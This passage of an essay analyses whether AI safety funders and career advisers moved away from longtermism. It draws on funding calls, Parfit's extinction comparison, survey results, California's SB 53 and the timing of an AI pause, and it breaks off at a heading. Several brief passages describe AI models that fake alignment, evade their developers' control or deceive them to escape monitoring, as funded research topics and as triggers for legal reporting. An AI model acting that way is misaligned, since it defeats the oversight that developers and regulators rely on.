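In its review of 2020, 80,000 Hours (2021) planned to continue all its programmes and help more people change careers. Its priority problems then included AI, biological risks, nuclear security, research on how to choose between causes, the growth of effective altruism, and better decision-making in institutions.

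On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours and its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, announced that the organisation would concentrate on AGI (*80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, 2025). According to a longer version, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, it would do "little to no investigation" of careers unrelated to AI and less to build the effective altruism community. It would keep its old articles online but probably publish no new ones on other subjects. Its job board would still list other jobs, but they would have to meet a higher standard.

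80,000 Hours would keep biosecurity on its agenda only where it overlaps with AI, and suggested that someone else might start a careers service for the rest of biosecurity and for nuclear security. It also told staff to judge new projects by how much they help AI go better, not by how closely they relate to AI. A general career guide passed this test because a book deal would bring in more readers.

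80,000 Hours gave three reasons for focusing on AI. It thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, "much sooner than most of us would have predicted five years ago". It wanted to act before laws and norms around AI had settled, and it thought it could help more people do so. On whether its values had changed, it wrote "No — not at all".

80,000 Hours' statements about its own values are weak evidence alone, but the subjects it dropped support them. An organisation that had come to care more about people alive today would have had good reason to keep advising people on pandemics and nuclear war, since either could kill millions of them even without AI. 80,000 Hours cut back on these subjects, and on research into how to choose between causes, whose benefits mostly come slowly. Shorter AI timelines explain both cuts.

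The announcement is also hard to read as a repackaging of longtermism. 80,000 Hours still described its goal as doing the most good for others "over the long term", and it named concern for future generations among the ideas that remain useful in an age of AGI. An organisation trying to hide its longtermism would probably have left both out.

80,000 Hours' review of 2023 to mid-2025 reports that Bowerman took over in January 2024, after a long period of interim leadership that followed the collapse of FTX. On 1 April 2025, twelve days after the announcement, the organisation also became independent of Effective Ventures, the charity it had been part of. New leaders often want a new strategy, and a newly independent organisation may find it easier to adopt one. The new strategy was also a smaller change for some staff than for others. AI had been at the top of the organisation's list since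 2016, and its advisers already preferred to speak to people interested in AI, while the podcast had covered many subjects.

Three months later, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) added AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group uses advanced AI to take control of one or more countries, near the top of the list. A power grab would be terrible for the people living there, and longtermists also fear that the resulting regime might never end, so it could have been added for either reason.

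The same update removed building effective altruism, improving institutions' decisions, and global priorities research (the study of how to choose between causes). 80,000 Hours said it did this for simplicity. These were ways of getting better at solving problems, and readers found it confusing to see them ranked beside the problems. That is a reasonable argument about how to organise a list, but the removed items were also among the least connected to any particular catastrophe, and under the new strategy, staff had little reason to write about them elsewhere.

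### The agenda for technical research

A call for proposals, unlike a list of grants, shows what a funder wants before anybody applies. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas. Open Philanthropy marked its favourite areas and those where grants would be especially hard to win.

| Group of areas | Areas | Favourites | Especially hard to win |
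|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing, in which one team tries to defeat another team's safeguards | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour, such as AI that only pretends to share its developers' aims | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Transparency, or understanding what happens inside a model | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Theories that would let people predict a model's behaviour | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |
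| Total | 21 | 8 | 3 |

Nearly all of the 21 research areas concern loss of control. Open Philanthropy said its main worry was that AI systems "might pursue goals that no one gave them and harm people in the process". Only one area, "robust unlearning", is obviously connected with misuse. It means removing a model's knowledge of subjects such as virology or hacking, and it wasn't one of Open Philanthropy's favourites. Research on jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its developers tried to prevent) might also help against criminals, but Open Philanthropy was especially interested in inputs that turn up by accident in ordinary use. None of the areas is about protecting models from theft. Open Philanthropy had a separate call for tests of dangerous capabilities, so the scant attention to misuse here doesn't mean it ignored the subject.

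Open Philanthropy explained the choice of areas with two scenarios. In one, AI agents can do most office work within a few years, and people need ways to keep them under control. In the other, AI becomes far more capable than people, and today's methods stop working because they depend on the AI being unable to outsmart anyone. Open Philanthropy uses the word "existential" in describing the second scenario, but neither explanation appeals to future generations.

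Open Philanthropy's favourites lean towards experiments on existing models. The three areas with the high bar include new approaches to superintelligence and conceptual work on what the risks are. A funder with short timelines might well choose this way, since fundamental research can take decades to become useful. But Open Philanthropy also admitted that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", which may explain the choice just as well.

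### The agenda for governance

Open Philanthropy (2024) announced its governance call in a newsletter covering May to July 2024. In the same newsletter, it reported that Karnofsky, who had led its longtermist work, was leaving for a think tank.

The call had six areas: technical tools for governance, government policy, AI companies' own policies, international agreements, law, and analysis of the threats. Because these are kinds of work rather than kinds of danger, readers can't tell from them what share was meant for misuse. The technical area includes security, such as protecting a trained model from hackers.

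The main text of Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* lists deliberate misuse as its first example of catastrophic harm and loss of control as its second. A footnote reverses the order, starting with the "permanent disempowerment or extinction of humanity" by misaligned AI, followed by weapons of mass destruction and then technological change so fast that it destabilises institutions. Open Philanthropy may have put misuse first in the main text because it is easier to explain to an official or a law professor, but the order of two examples is weak evidence.

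Open Philanthropy told applicants that knowing the outlook behind its AI grants would probably improve their chances. The first item on its suggested reading list was Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* series, which argues that AI could make this century decisive for humanity's whole future. The longtermist argument therefore still appeared in 2024, though in a footnote. Open Philanthropy added that it expected many strong applicants to disagree with most of its staff.

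It also excluded governance work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". That rules out most of what Loi and colleagues want, such as better protection against discriminatory algorithms, unless an applicant can connect it with a catastrophe. Critics who say that these funders leave out present harms can cite this condition of applying instead of inferring the exclusion from the grants.

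When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, the call moved to the new website with the same six areas and exclusion. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* also tells applicants that the organisation is nonpartisan and welcomes proposals "from across the political spectrum". Both versions say that AI could cause catastrophic harm soon, "e.g. in the next 15 years". That phrase stayed the same through about a year and a half of rapid progress in AI, which suggests that nobody was adjusting the public wording to the latest forecast.

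Coefficient Giving closed the call on 25 January 2026. It expected to give more for AI governance that year, but wanted its staff to look for critical gaps instead of waiting for applications.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, take on no new causes in the near term. The sub-causes made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one area, so leaving them was never going to change the field's funding much. The announcement matters more for showing what the main donors gave up when they decided they were doing too much.

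Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy listed the sub-causes when they announced the decision, but people close to the affected groups soon identified several, including the welfare of wild animals and of farmed invertebrates such as shrimp. Some organisations in the rationalist community also lost support. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, as a new area, but Good Ventures didn't plan to fund it.

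Good Ventures said that working on so many subjects had "stretched us too thin", and its leaders wanted to focus on work they had time for and believed in. It said that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It accepted that it was probably giving up significant chances to do good. Berger apologised to the grantees and warned that relying so heavily on one funder was a risk, especially for work on global catastrophes.

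In a later, fuller account, Moskovitz said he thought the abandoned subjects were probably valuable but created problems for the wider movement as well as for him. Research on digital minds, for instance, might encourage people to think that AI safety is about conscious machines turning against us, as in the Terminator films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He objected when readers reduced this to public relations. Each unusual grant also used up his attention, energy and political influence, which were more limited than his money. He considered digital minds worthy of moral concern and hoped another donor would fund the research.

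Critics replied that people who plan to control AI systems ought to find out whether those systems can suffer. They also pointed out that most of the bad press about effective altruism had concerned FTX and the fear of human extinction, and that Good Ventures was still funding work on preventing it.

These cuts fell on subjects that outsiders find strange and that Good Ventures' leaders had little wish to defend. A donor who had turned away from the far future would have made different cuts, because these affected work on both future and living beings. Digital minds matter greatly to many longtermists, who think most future people may be digital. Wild animals and shrimp, which were also cut, are alive now.

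Good Ventures also partly reversed its position. By October 2025 it was willing to consider research on digital minds again, along with a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy and some work on "macrostrategy", the study of humanity's very long-run prospects. Macrostrategy is close to longtermism's central concerns, so the renewed interest is surprising if the funder was abandoning longtermism.

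### Barnes's prediction

In 2023 Barnes predicted that some longtermist causes would lose their support if the word "longtermism" was dropped. These causes aim to improve the long-term future by means other than preventing a particular catastrophe. His examples included reforming institutions, global priorities research, saving money to give in later centuries, and changing the direction of civilisation. Barnes wrote that if preventing extinction takes humanity from 0% to 1% of its potential, getting from 1% to 100% would be worth 99 times as much, and a focus on catastrophes might leave it out.

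Townsend denied that public relations explained Giving What We Can's new wording, and agreed that moving away from longtermism affects "what we prioritise". Arepo thought longtermists had neglected the direction of civilisation all along because it is hard to think about. If so, there was little work on it to lose.

Much of what has happened since then fits the prediction:

- 80,000 Hours took institutional decision-making and global priorities research off its list.
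- Coefficient Giving said in February 2026 that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, in an update to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on using AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. Open Philanthropy had listed forecasting under global catastrophic risks, but better forecasts would help with almost any decision.
- Good Ventures was working towards spending down its fortune, which is the opposite of saving it for later centuries.

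Work on the direction of civilisation is the exception. Macrostrategy became eligible for Good Ventures funding again, and Open Philanthropy expressed interest in "better futures" in October 2025.

Barnes expected the change in language to cause these losses, but the organisations gave other reasons. 80,000 Hours cited AGI, and Good Ventures cited its limited time. Both reasons would have applied even if everybody had kept saying "longtermism". The new vocabulary may still have made these subjects easier to drop, since work on institutions or distant centuries doesn't obviously belong under "global catastrophic risks", but this is a guess that comparing agendas can't confirm.

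### Objections from inside the movement

Some effective altruists think the field has narrowed too far. *Whither cause prioritization and connection with the good?*, an essay reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. Its writer calls 80,000 Hours the clearest example, because it was created to compare problems and had in effect announced that it had finished comparing them.

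Replying for 80,000 Hours, Arden Koehler said that organisations have always had to aim at some intermediate result on the way to doing good, and Jess Binksmith hoped that an explicit focus on AGI would make 80,000 Hours' views "more clear and transparent". The essay's writer partly accepts this, and says that people who ran effective altruist groups had always measured success mainly by how many members moved into AI. This is uncomfortable news for anyone who joined such a group in 2020 expecting an open-minded comparison of causes.

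The essay also contains some of the best evidence for the charge of concealment, from a writer who shares the goals. "We actually care about the overall moral value of the long run future," the writer says, and making AI less racist counts for little by that standard. Yet the writer calls the more successful organisations "skittish" about describing their aims even as human survival, for fear of putting off talented people, and describes the hope that recruits will "catch on" once they have a job.

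The essay's example is BlueDot Impact, which runs popular courses on AI safety. According to the essay, BlueDot's most digestible summary of AI's risks covers discrimination, copyright, the exploitation of workers, privacy, loneliness and accidents with self-driving cars before catastrophes. The writer had met several people who finished the course apparently unaware that anyone worried about existential risk, so it would not have been a very effective way to covertly promote longtermism.

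This is one person's impression, and the writer admits to fictionalising the retreat that opens the essay. But it points to something that the usual argument about sincerity leaves out, which is that an organisation can start by changing its language and end up changing its priorities. A reader's comment on *Whither cause prioritization and connection with the good?* describes three ways this could happen:

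- Staff may keep their original aim but go on gathering influence for so long that they never use it.
- An organisation may hire people for their connections, who care about other things, until the staff most worried about extinction leave.
- People who want respect may adjust to whatever their new colleagues in government respect, such as work on discrimination or better products.

In each case, critics who see only repackaging would be right at the beginning and wrong later on.

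In October 2025 MacAskill proposed that effective altruists work on more aspects of the transition to a society with AGI than "AI safety" usually covers, such as the moral status of digital minds and the risk that a few people use AI to seize power. He was asking people who care about the long-term future to consider issues beyond extinction, much as he had in his answer to Alexander three years earlier.

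Funders moved partly in this direction, though not obviously because of him. 80,000 Hours had added power grabs as a topic in June, and Good Ventures was already willing again to consider funding work on digital minds. The Transformative AI Fund later allowed for a few grants of this kind. None of these funders has published a budget for such work close to the sums for technical safety.

Coefficient Giving's funding call on health and wellbeing in an age of transformative AI also goes beyond AI safety. According to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), it covers risks as well as benefits and isn't meant for building new AI tools. It applies a long-standing concern for the global poor to AI, so the turn towards AI came from people who already worked for those alive today, not from a change within AI safety.

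### New values, new opportunities or new descriptions

Almost all of these changes can be explained without a change in values. 80,000 Hours acted on a forecast, and it cut work for both living and future people. MIRI lost faith in its earlier plan. Open Philanthropy's technical call is consistent with shorter timelines, but also with the arrival of models on which researchers could run useful experiments. The new line in the governance call changed how Coefficient Giving described itself but not the six areas. The Long-Term Future Fund's successor was mostly an accurate name for what the fund's managers already did.

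Good Ventures' withdrawal fits none of these well. Its donors no longer wanted to answer for the work, though they still valued it and hadn't found it useless. When one couple supplies so much of a field's money, their patience and their sense of what they can defend in public may determine which causes survive, regardless of what anyone in the field believes about future generations.

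## Whether the field works on catastrophes humanity could recover from

Almost every change in the field's agenda since 2020 would suit both a funder who counts only people alive today and one who thinks mainly about the far future. The two would disagree more sharply about disasters that humanity could recover from. If AI safety organisations have really turned towards people alive today, they should care about such disasters roughly in proportion to the number of people who would die.

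### Parfit's three outcomes

The best-known version of this disagreement comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asks which of the two differences is greater. He thinks most people would choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believes the difference between 99% and 100% is "very much greater".

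A war that killed 99% of the 8.2 billion people alive would cause about 8.1 billion deaths, and killing the rest would add 82 million. For someone who counts only these deaths, the first loss is 99 times as bad as the second. A longtermist also counts everyone who would have lived later. Even on Greaves and MacAskill's very cautious estimate of 10¹⁴ future people, extinction would mean about 12,000 times as many lives lost as the 99% war, if the survivors of that war recovered.

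Parfit points out that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. He expects two very different groups to agree that extinction would be uniquely bad. Classical utilitarians would mourn the loss of future happiness. People who care little about the sum of happiness but value science, art and progress towards a just world would mourn the loss of future achievements. A funder can therefore treat extinction as uniquely bad without accepting the total view of population ethics.

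Balwit's *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* uses the same comparison to answer Torres. Balwit asks readers to picture the world 50, 500 and several thousand years after each war. After one, the survivors grieve and struggle but may eventually repopulate the world, while after the other the Earth stays barren. Balwit insists that longtermists still care about smaller disasters, but accepts that many encourage people to work on existential risks instead. Longtermists have stated this priority openly, at least when writing about longtermism.

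### A choice between two projects

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects. Project A lowers the risk of a disaster that would kill 10% of humanity, and Project B lowers the risk of extinction.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths if the disaster happens | 820 million | 8.2 billion |
| Fall in the risk | 1 percentage point | 0.05 percentage points |
| Living people saved in expectation | 8.2 million | 4.1 million |
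| Future lives saved in expectation, if 10¹⁴ people are still to come | None | 50 billion |

A funder who counts only people alive today should choose A, which saves twice as many of them. A longtermist should choose B.

A funder who chooses B may be thinking of the next few generations, though, rather than of people millions of years from now. B saves 4.1 million fewer living people than A, but its effect on future generations makes up for that if extinction would prevent more than 8.2 billion later lives, which is about one more generation the size of the present one.

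The choice also becomes less clear if A's disaster could itself lead to extinction, for example because the survivors fight a second war. If there is a 5% chance of this, A lowers the risk of extinction by 5% of one percentage point, or 0.05 points, the same as B. A still saves more living people, so both funders should choose A. They disagree only if the chance is below 5%.

Commenters on Barnes's *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift* (2023) disagreed about how likely humanity would be to recover from a catastrophe. Titotal could easily imagine a virus that killed half the world, but not one that also reached everyone in bunkers, remote villages and Antarctica. Another commenter replied that a few thousand survivors might never rebuild, because they would be vulnerable to other dangers for a long time. A sceptic answered that such a disaster would also end climate change and make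 nuclear war and advanced AI less likely. Arepo thought effective altruists were far too confident that a collapsed civilisation would one day spread through space. If he is right, much of the risk to humanity's long-term future may come from disasters that don't kill everyone, and longtermists have reason to fund the same work as people who care only about those alive today.

This argument mostly concerns disasters that leave very few survivors. A disaster that leaves more than seven billion people alive seems much less likely to end in extinction, so a funder's attitude to moderately large disasters is better evidence of its values than its attitude to near-extinction.

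Arepo also objected to the popular pitch for AI safety that Nanda and Alexander had recommended, which was to tell people that AI might kill them and everyone they know. He thought this was misleading when it came from someone who takes seriously only catastrophes with almost no survivors. He has a point, because a listener who fears for her own life would expect the speaker to care about preventing A's disaster, which has a one in ten chance of killing her.

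Parfit once recommended something more deceptive. He argued that a risky energy policy could cause a disaster centuries later without being worse for its victims, because under a safer policy different people would have been born. He wrote in a published book that this conclusion "should if possible be concealed" from the people deciding whether to expand nuclear energy, because they would choose better if they wrongly believed the policy was against the victims' interests. The remark shows that one of the philosophers who most influenced longtermism was willing, in at least one case, to let officials act on a reason he thought false. It isn't evidence of what any AI funder did forty years later.

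### How the public judges extinction

Parfit only guessed what most people would say. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested his guess on 1,251 British adults. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the share of people killed from 99% to 80%, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and everyone dying worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying.

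Of the 257 people who saw this plain version, 213 gave the expected ranking. Only 50 of them, or 23%, thought the larger difference was between 80% and 100%. Schubert and colleagues randomly gave the other participants one of four different versions:

- The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people.
- The catastrophe leaves people unable to have children but doesn't kill them.
- The catastrophe kills people, but a note asks participants to consider the long-term consequences and explains that humanity could have a long future unless everyone dies.
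- The catastrophe kills people, but any survivors recover and humanity goes on to a very long future without war, crime or depression.

Schubert and colleagues repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. They also gave two versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. Among participants who gave the expected ranking, the table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, meaning they thought the larger difference was between 80% and 100%.

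| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People devoted to existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested | Not tested |
| No children | 47% | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The zebra and childlessness versions support the first part, because more people found extinction uniquely bad when no humans died. The childlessness result in America, however, narrowly missed statistical significance. The reminder supports the second part, because participants apparently cared about the future once someone mentioned it, and cared more if it would be wonderful.

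The last column matters most for AI safety. Only 28 people in it answered the question about the plain version, and Schubert and colleagues had recruited them through effective altruist newsletters and groups concerned with existential risk. But 24 of the 28 found extinction uniquely bad without prompting, compared with fewer than a quarter of the public. So in 2019, people devoted to this cause judged catastrophes much as Parfit did. Asking the same question of people who joined the field after 2022 would be an easy way to find out whether newcomers think differently.

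Later research has studied how much priority the public gives extinction but has not repeated Parfit's comparison. In Coleman, Caviola and colleagues' *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), between 66% and 70% of people surveyed in the United States and China said that extinction within a century would be bad. When 251 Americans ranked eight social issues, extinction came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above transport and car crashes.

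The median American in one of these surveys put the risk of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to reach 30% before preventing it should be society's top priority. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues first asked half of them how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it should be the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it didn't make people favor preventing extinction more when they had to choose between it and other causes. A 10-to-15-minute lesson in multiplying probabilities by consequences didn't change people's priorities either.

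Many people care about humanity's survival for its own sake. When asked why extinction would be bad, study participants gave the loss of all human progress and a duty to future generations among their strongest reasons. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues' *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity* describes a study in which people preferred a smaller humanity that lasts longer, for example one million people at a time for 300,000 years. More people may agree with Parfit's second group, who care about what humanity might still achieve, than with the utilitarians.

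Like the research on protesters, these results give a campaigner a good reason to talk about deaths among the living, whatever her own values.

### Catastrophe in American law

The 2020 research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* deals only with human extinction, because people can agree more easily on what extinction is than on what counts as a global catastrophe. It adds that many ways of preventing extinction should also help against lesser disasters.

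Five years later, AI safety groups supported a California law that applies to far smaller disasters. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier" models, which take an exceptional amount of computing power to train. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Shulman and Thornley's definition of a global catastrophe requires 100 million times as many victims.

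The harm also has to come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

An earlier version of the California bill had a higher threshold. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law for frontier models, also started with a higher one.

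| Version | People harmed | Property damage |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of SB 53, 2025 | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion |
| SB 53, enacted September 2025 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion |
| RAISE Act before its 2026 amendment | At least 100 deaths | $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |

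The first row comes from a California Assembly committee's analysis, and the third from Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York's governor signed the final amendment in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that both states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk. New York therefore seems to have chosen the lower number to match California, rather than because it made a separate judgement about how many deaths make a catastrophe.

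Support for these laws may mean that AI safety groups have come to care about disasters that humanity would easily survive, but a strict longtermist could also support them as a politically achievable step towards preventing extinction. She would have little interest in an incident that injures 51 people, unless it might lead to something much worse. But any disaster that kills everyone also kills more than 50 people, so a law with a low threshold still covers the disasters she cares about. Companies would have to look for the same dangerous abilities in their models whether the threshold was low or high. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* argues that governments need companies to disclose what their systems can do and how they manage catastrophic risk, which is useful for dangers of any size.

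California's recent history supports this second reading. One version of the first bill, SB 1047, reproduced in California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have created a state office to review developers' annual certifications. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. According to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the next bill was much narrower and relied mainly on transparency. A large coalition supported it, including AI safety groups, labour organisations and the AI company Anthropic. To meet objections, legislators dropped independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The law's supporters were willing to accept less than they wanted.

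Compromise doesn't explain the number 50, however, because lowering the threshold from 100 extends the law to more incidents, and industry lobbyists would be unlikely to ask for that. Compromise is a better explanation for the weak duties and small fines than for the broad definition of catastrophe.

The three ways in which the harm must happen show the focus of SB 53 better than the number of victims does. They mostly involve weapons of mass destruction or AI that acts without human control, which are also what people who fear extinction worry about most. If a faulty AI system killed more than 50 patients by giving them the wrong dose of a drug, that would probably not count as a catastrophic risk under the law. Neither, apparently, would a cyberattack that human criminals supervised closely.

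SB 53 also requires a company to report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company must report this even if nobody has been hurt. Someone who fears that a later model could take control would want this warning, even if they care only about people alive today and expect such a model within ten years. The drafters may also have left out medical errors because they thought other laws covered them. SB 53 fits a concern with extinction better than a general concern with large accidents, but it doesn't show whether that concern is for living people or future ones.

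The same difficulty now affects the safety frameworks of AI companies. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* explains that companies used to make these commitments voluntarily. SB 53 made them a legal duty for about five to eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks as the law defines them, though it can choose its own thresholds for dangerous abilities and arrange them in tiers. A company's framework may therefore cover a disaster with 51 victims because the law requires it, rather than because of its leaders' ethics.

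### Pandemics and cyberattacks

Humanity has recovered from every pandemic so far, so biosecurity seems a natural place to look for work on recoverable disasters. Coefficient Giving's commitments to biosecurity grew at least fivefold between 2024 and late summer 2026. This is weak evidence of a turn towards people alive today, because Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments grew about as fast and it published no matching figures from when it was called Open Philanthropy.

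The purpose of the grants matters more than the total. Suppose one programme pays for influenza vaccine factories, and another stores protective suits so that essential workers can keep power and water running during an engineered pandemic far worse than any in history. The factories resemble Project A, and the suits Project B. A funder that moved money from suits to factories would be giving recoverable disasters more weight, or at least have decided that factories save more lives than it had thought. But many projects serve both purposes. For example, a laboratory that tests sewage for new viruses could detect both ordinary and engineered pandemics.

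Cyberattacks could provide a clearer test. An attack that shut down hospitals and power stations might kill thousands of people but would be unlikely to end humanity on its own. Paying to protect those hospitals would therefore make most sense for someone who cares about the immediate victims. Paying to test whether an AI model can break into computers is more ambiguous, because the results can also reveal a risk of loss of control, which longtermists fear too.

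The examples funders have described, such as Open Philanthropy's 2024 benchmark grants, mostly involve testing models, which doesn't directly protect hospitals. Coefficient Giving's published totals for AI don't show how much goes to defending the public.

### Who survives the disaster

Funding for recovery after a disaster would be better evidence, but only if we know whom it helps. After a nuclear war that filled the sky with smoke and ruined harvests for several years, one project might feed a billion people who would otherwise starve. Another might keep 10,000 people alive in refuges, so that humanity would survive even if everyone outside died. The food project would save 100,000 times as many living people, and anyone who counts only them should choose it unless refuges are extraordinarily cheap. A longtermist might choose the refuges if she thought the war could otherwise cause extinction.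 If a funder counted both projects as "resilience", we couldn't tell from its total spending on resilience which one it had favored, and so couldn't use that total to infer its values.

The most informative figure would be how much worse a funder considers extinction than a disaster that kills one person in ten. For someone who counts only deaths among people alive today, extinction is exactly ten times as bad. Project B is the better choice if extinction is more than 20 times as bad, assuming the smaller disaster wouldn't lead to extinction. A funder that compares grants for pandemics, nuclear war and AI has to use some such ratio, even if nobody writes it down. If its staff used 1,000 in 2021 and 10 in 2026, its values have almost certainly changed. If they still use 1,000, the phrase "global catastrophic risks" describes their work without explaining why they chose it.

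Future campaigns could also help distinguish between the two readings of SB 53. From 2027, a state department must recommend yearly updates to the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. Those definitions don't include the threshold for the number of victims, so anyone who wants to change it will have to persuade the legislature. Advocates who care about recoverable disasters for their own sake should want the law to cover cyberattacks directed by people and deadly errors by AI systems. Those who accepted the law as a step towards preventing extinction would probably rather bring back the independent audits and put stricter limits on the most capable models.

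## Whether a pause on AI makes sense for people alive today

Stricter limits on the most capable models would slow AI development, and people alive today may have more to lose from delay than future generations. If advanced AI could cure most diseases and stop ageing, people it could have saved would die every year it was delayed. People born centuries from now would lose hardly anything, because the cures would exist long before they needed them. A longtermist can therefore accept a long delay for a small gain in safety, while someone who counts only people alive today has to weigh that gain against the number of them who would die during the delay.

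### How much safety a year of delay has to buy

About 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the 8.2 billion alive. If AI would end all those deaths as soon as it arrived, but might also kill everyone, a one-year pause would lead to about 62 million more deaths. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 82 million lives in expectation, so the pause would be worthwhile for people alive today only if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

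A ten-year pause would have to lower the risk by roughly 7.5 percentage points to make sense for people alive today. If the risk were only 5% at the start, ten years would be too long even if the pause eliminated it.

A longtermist would accept a one-year pause for a much smaller reduction in risk. On Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate of 10¹⁴ future people, lowering the risk by one percentage point saves a trillion future lives in expectation, so the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by 0.00006 points. The threshold for people alive today also depends heavily on how much AI would benefit them.

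| Assumption | Fall in extinction risk that justifies a one-year pause |
|---|---|
| AI ends all deaths at once | 0.75 points |
| The same, but launching AI today carries a 10% risk of extinction | 0.68 points |
| AI prevents one death in ten | 0.08 points |
| AI gives everyone ten more years of life | 0.15 points |
| AI ends all deaths, but the pause itself adds 0.5 points of risk | 1.25 points |
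| AI ends all deaths, and 10¹⁴ future people also count | 0.00006 points |

The ten-year case counts years of life instead of lives. People who die during the pause each lose the ten extra years AI would have given them. If humanity went extinct, everyone would lose about 50 years on average, the 40 they could already expect plus the ten from AI. If AI extended lives by much more than ten years, the threshold would rise back towards 0.75 points, because people who died during the pause would lose almost as much as people who died in the extinction.

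Slow medical progress after AI arrives makes less difference to the harm from a pause than one might expect. Even if the cures took a decade to reach patients, a one-year pause would delay them by another year, and the people they would have saved in that year would die. The pause would cause fewer deaths only if AI saved fewer people or if some of the cures would have come without it.

Longtermists also have a reason not to wait forever, because war, pandemics and other dangers could destroy humanity in the meantime. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs this background risk against the one-off risk of launching AI. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would reduce the risk from AI by no more than the background risk for that year. If the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, a longtermist should launch once a year's work lowers the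 risk from AI by less than about 0.1 percentage points. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and found it worrying that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more.

### Bostrom in 2003 and 2026

Nick Bostrom has argued both sides of this question. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk above all other priorities, and calculated that a one-percentage-point reduction would justify a delay of more than ten million years. For people alive today, the same reduction would justify a delay of about 16 months, by the simple calculation above.

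Twenty-three years later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asked how long humanity should wait to build superintelligence if only existing people count. He left the impersonal view, which includes everyone who might ever live, for future work. He prefers to compare building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some writers had. The operation might kill the patient, but without it the disease will, and about 170,000 people already die every day. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

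He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes that people have 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

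(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

The 97% figure depends on an enormous gain in lifespan. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy by only 20 years, to 60, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%. It would be 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good. When a reader objected to the 97%, Bostrom answered that he had not meant to call such a risk acceptable. He wanted to show only that life expectancy would go up under those assumptions, because he had seen opponents of AI claim or imply the opposite.

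### How long to wait

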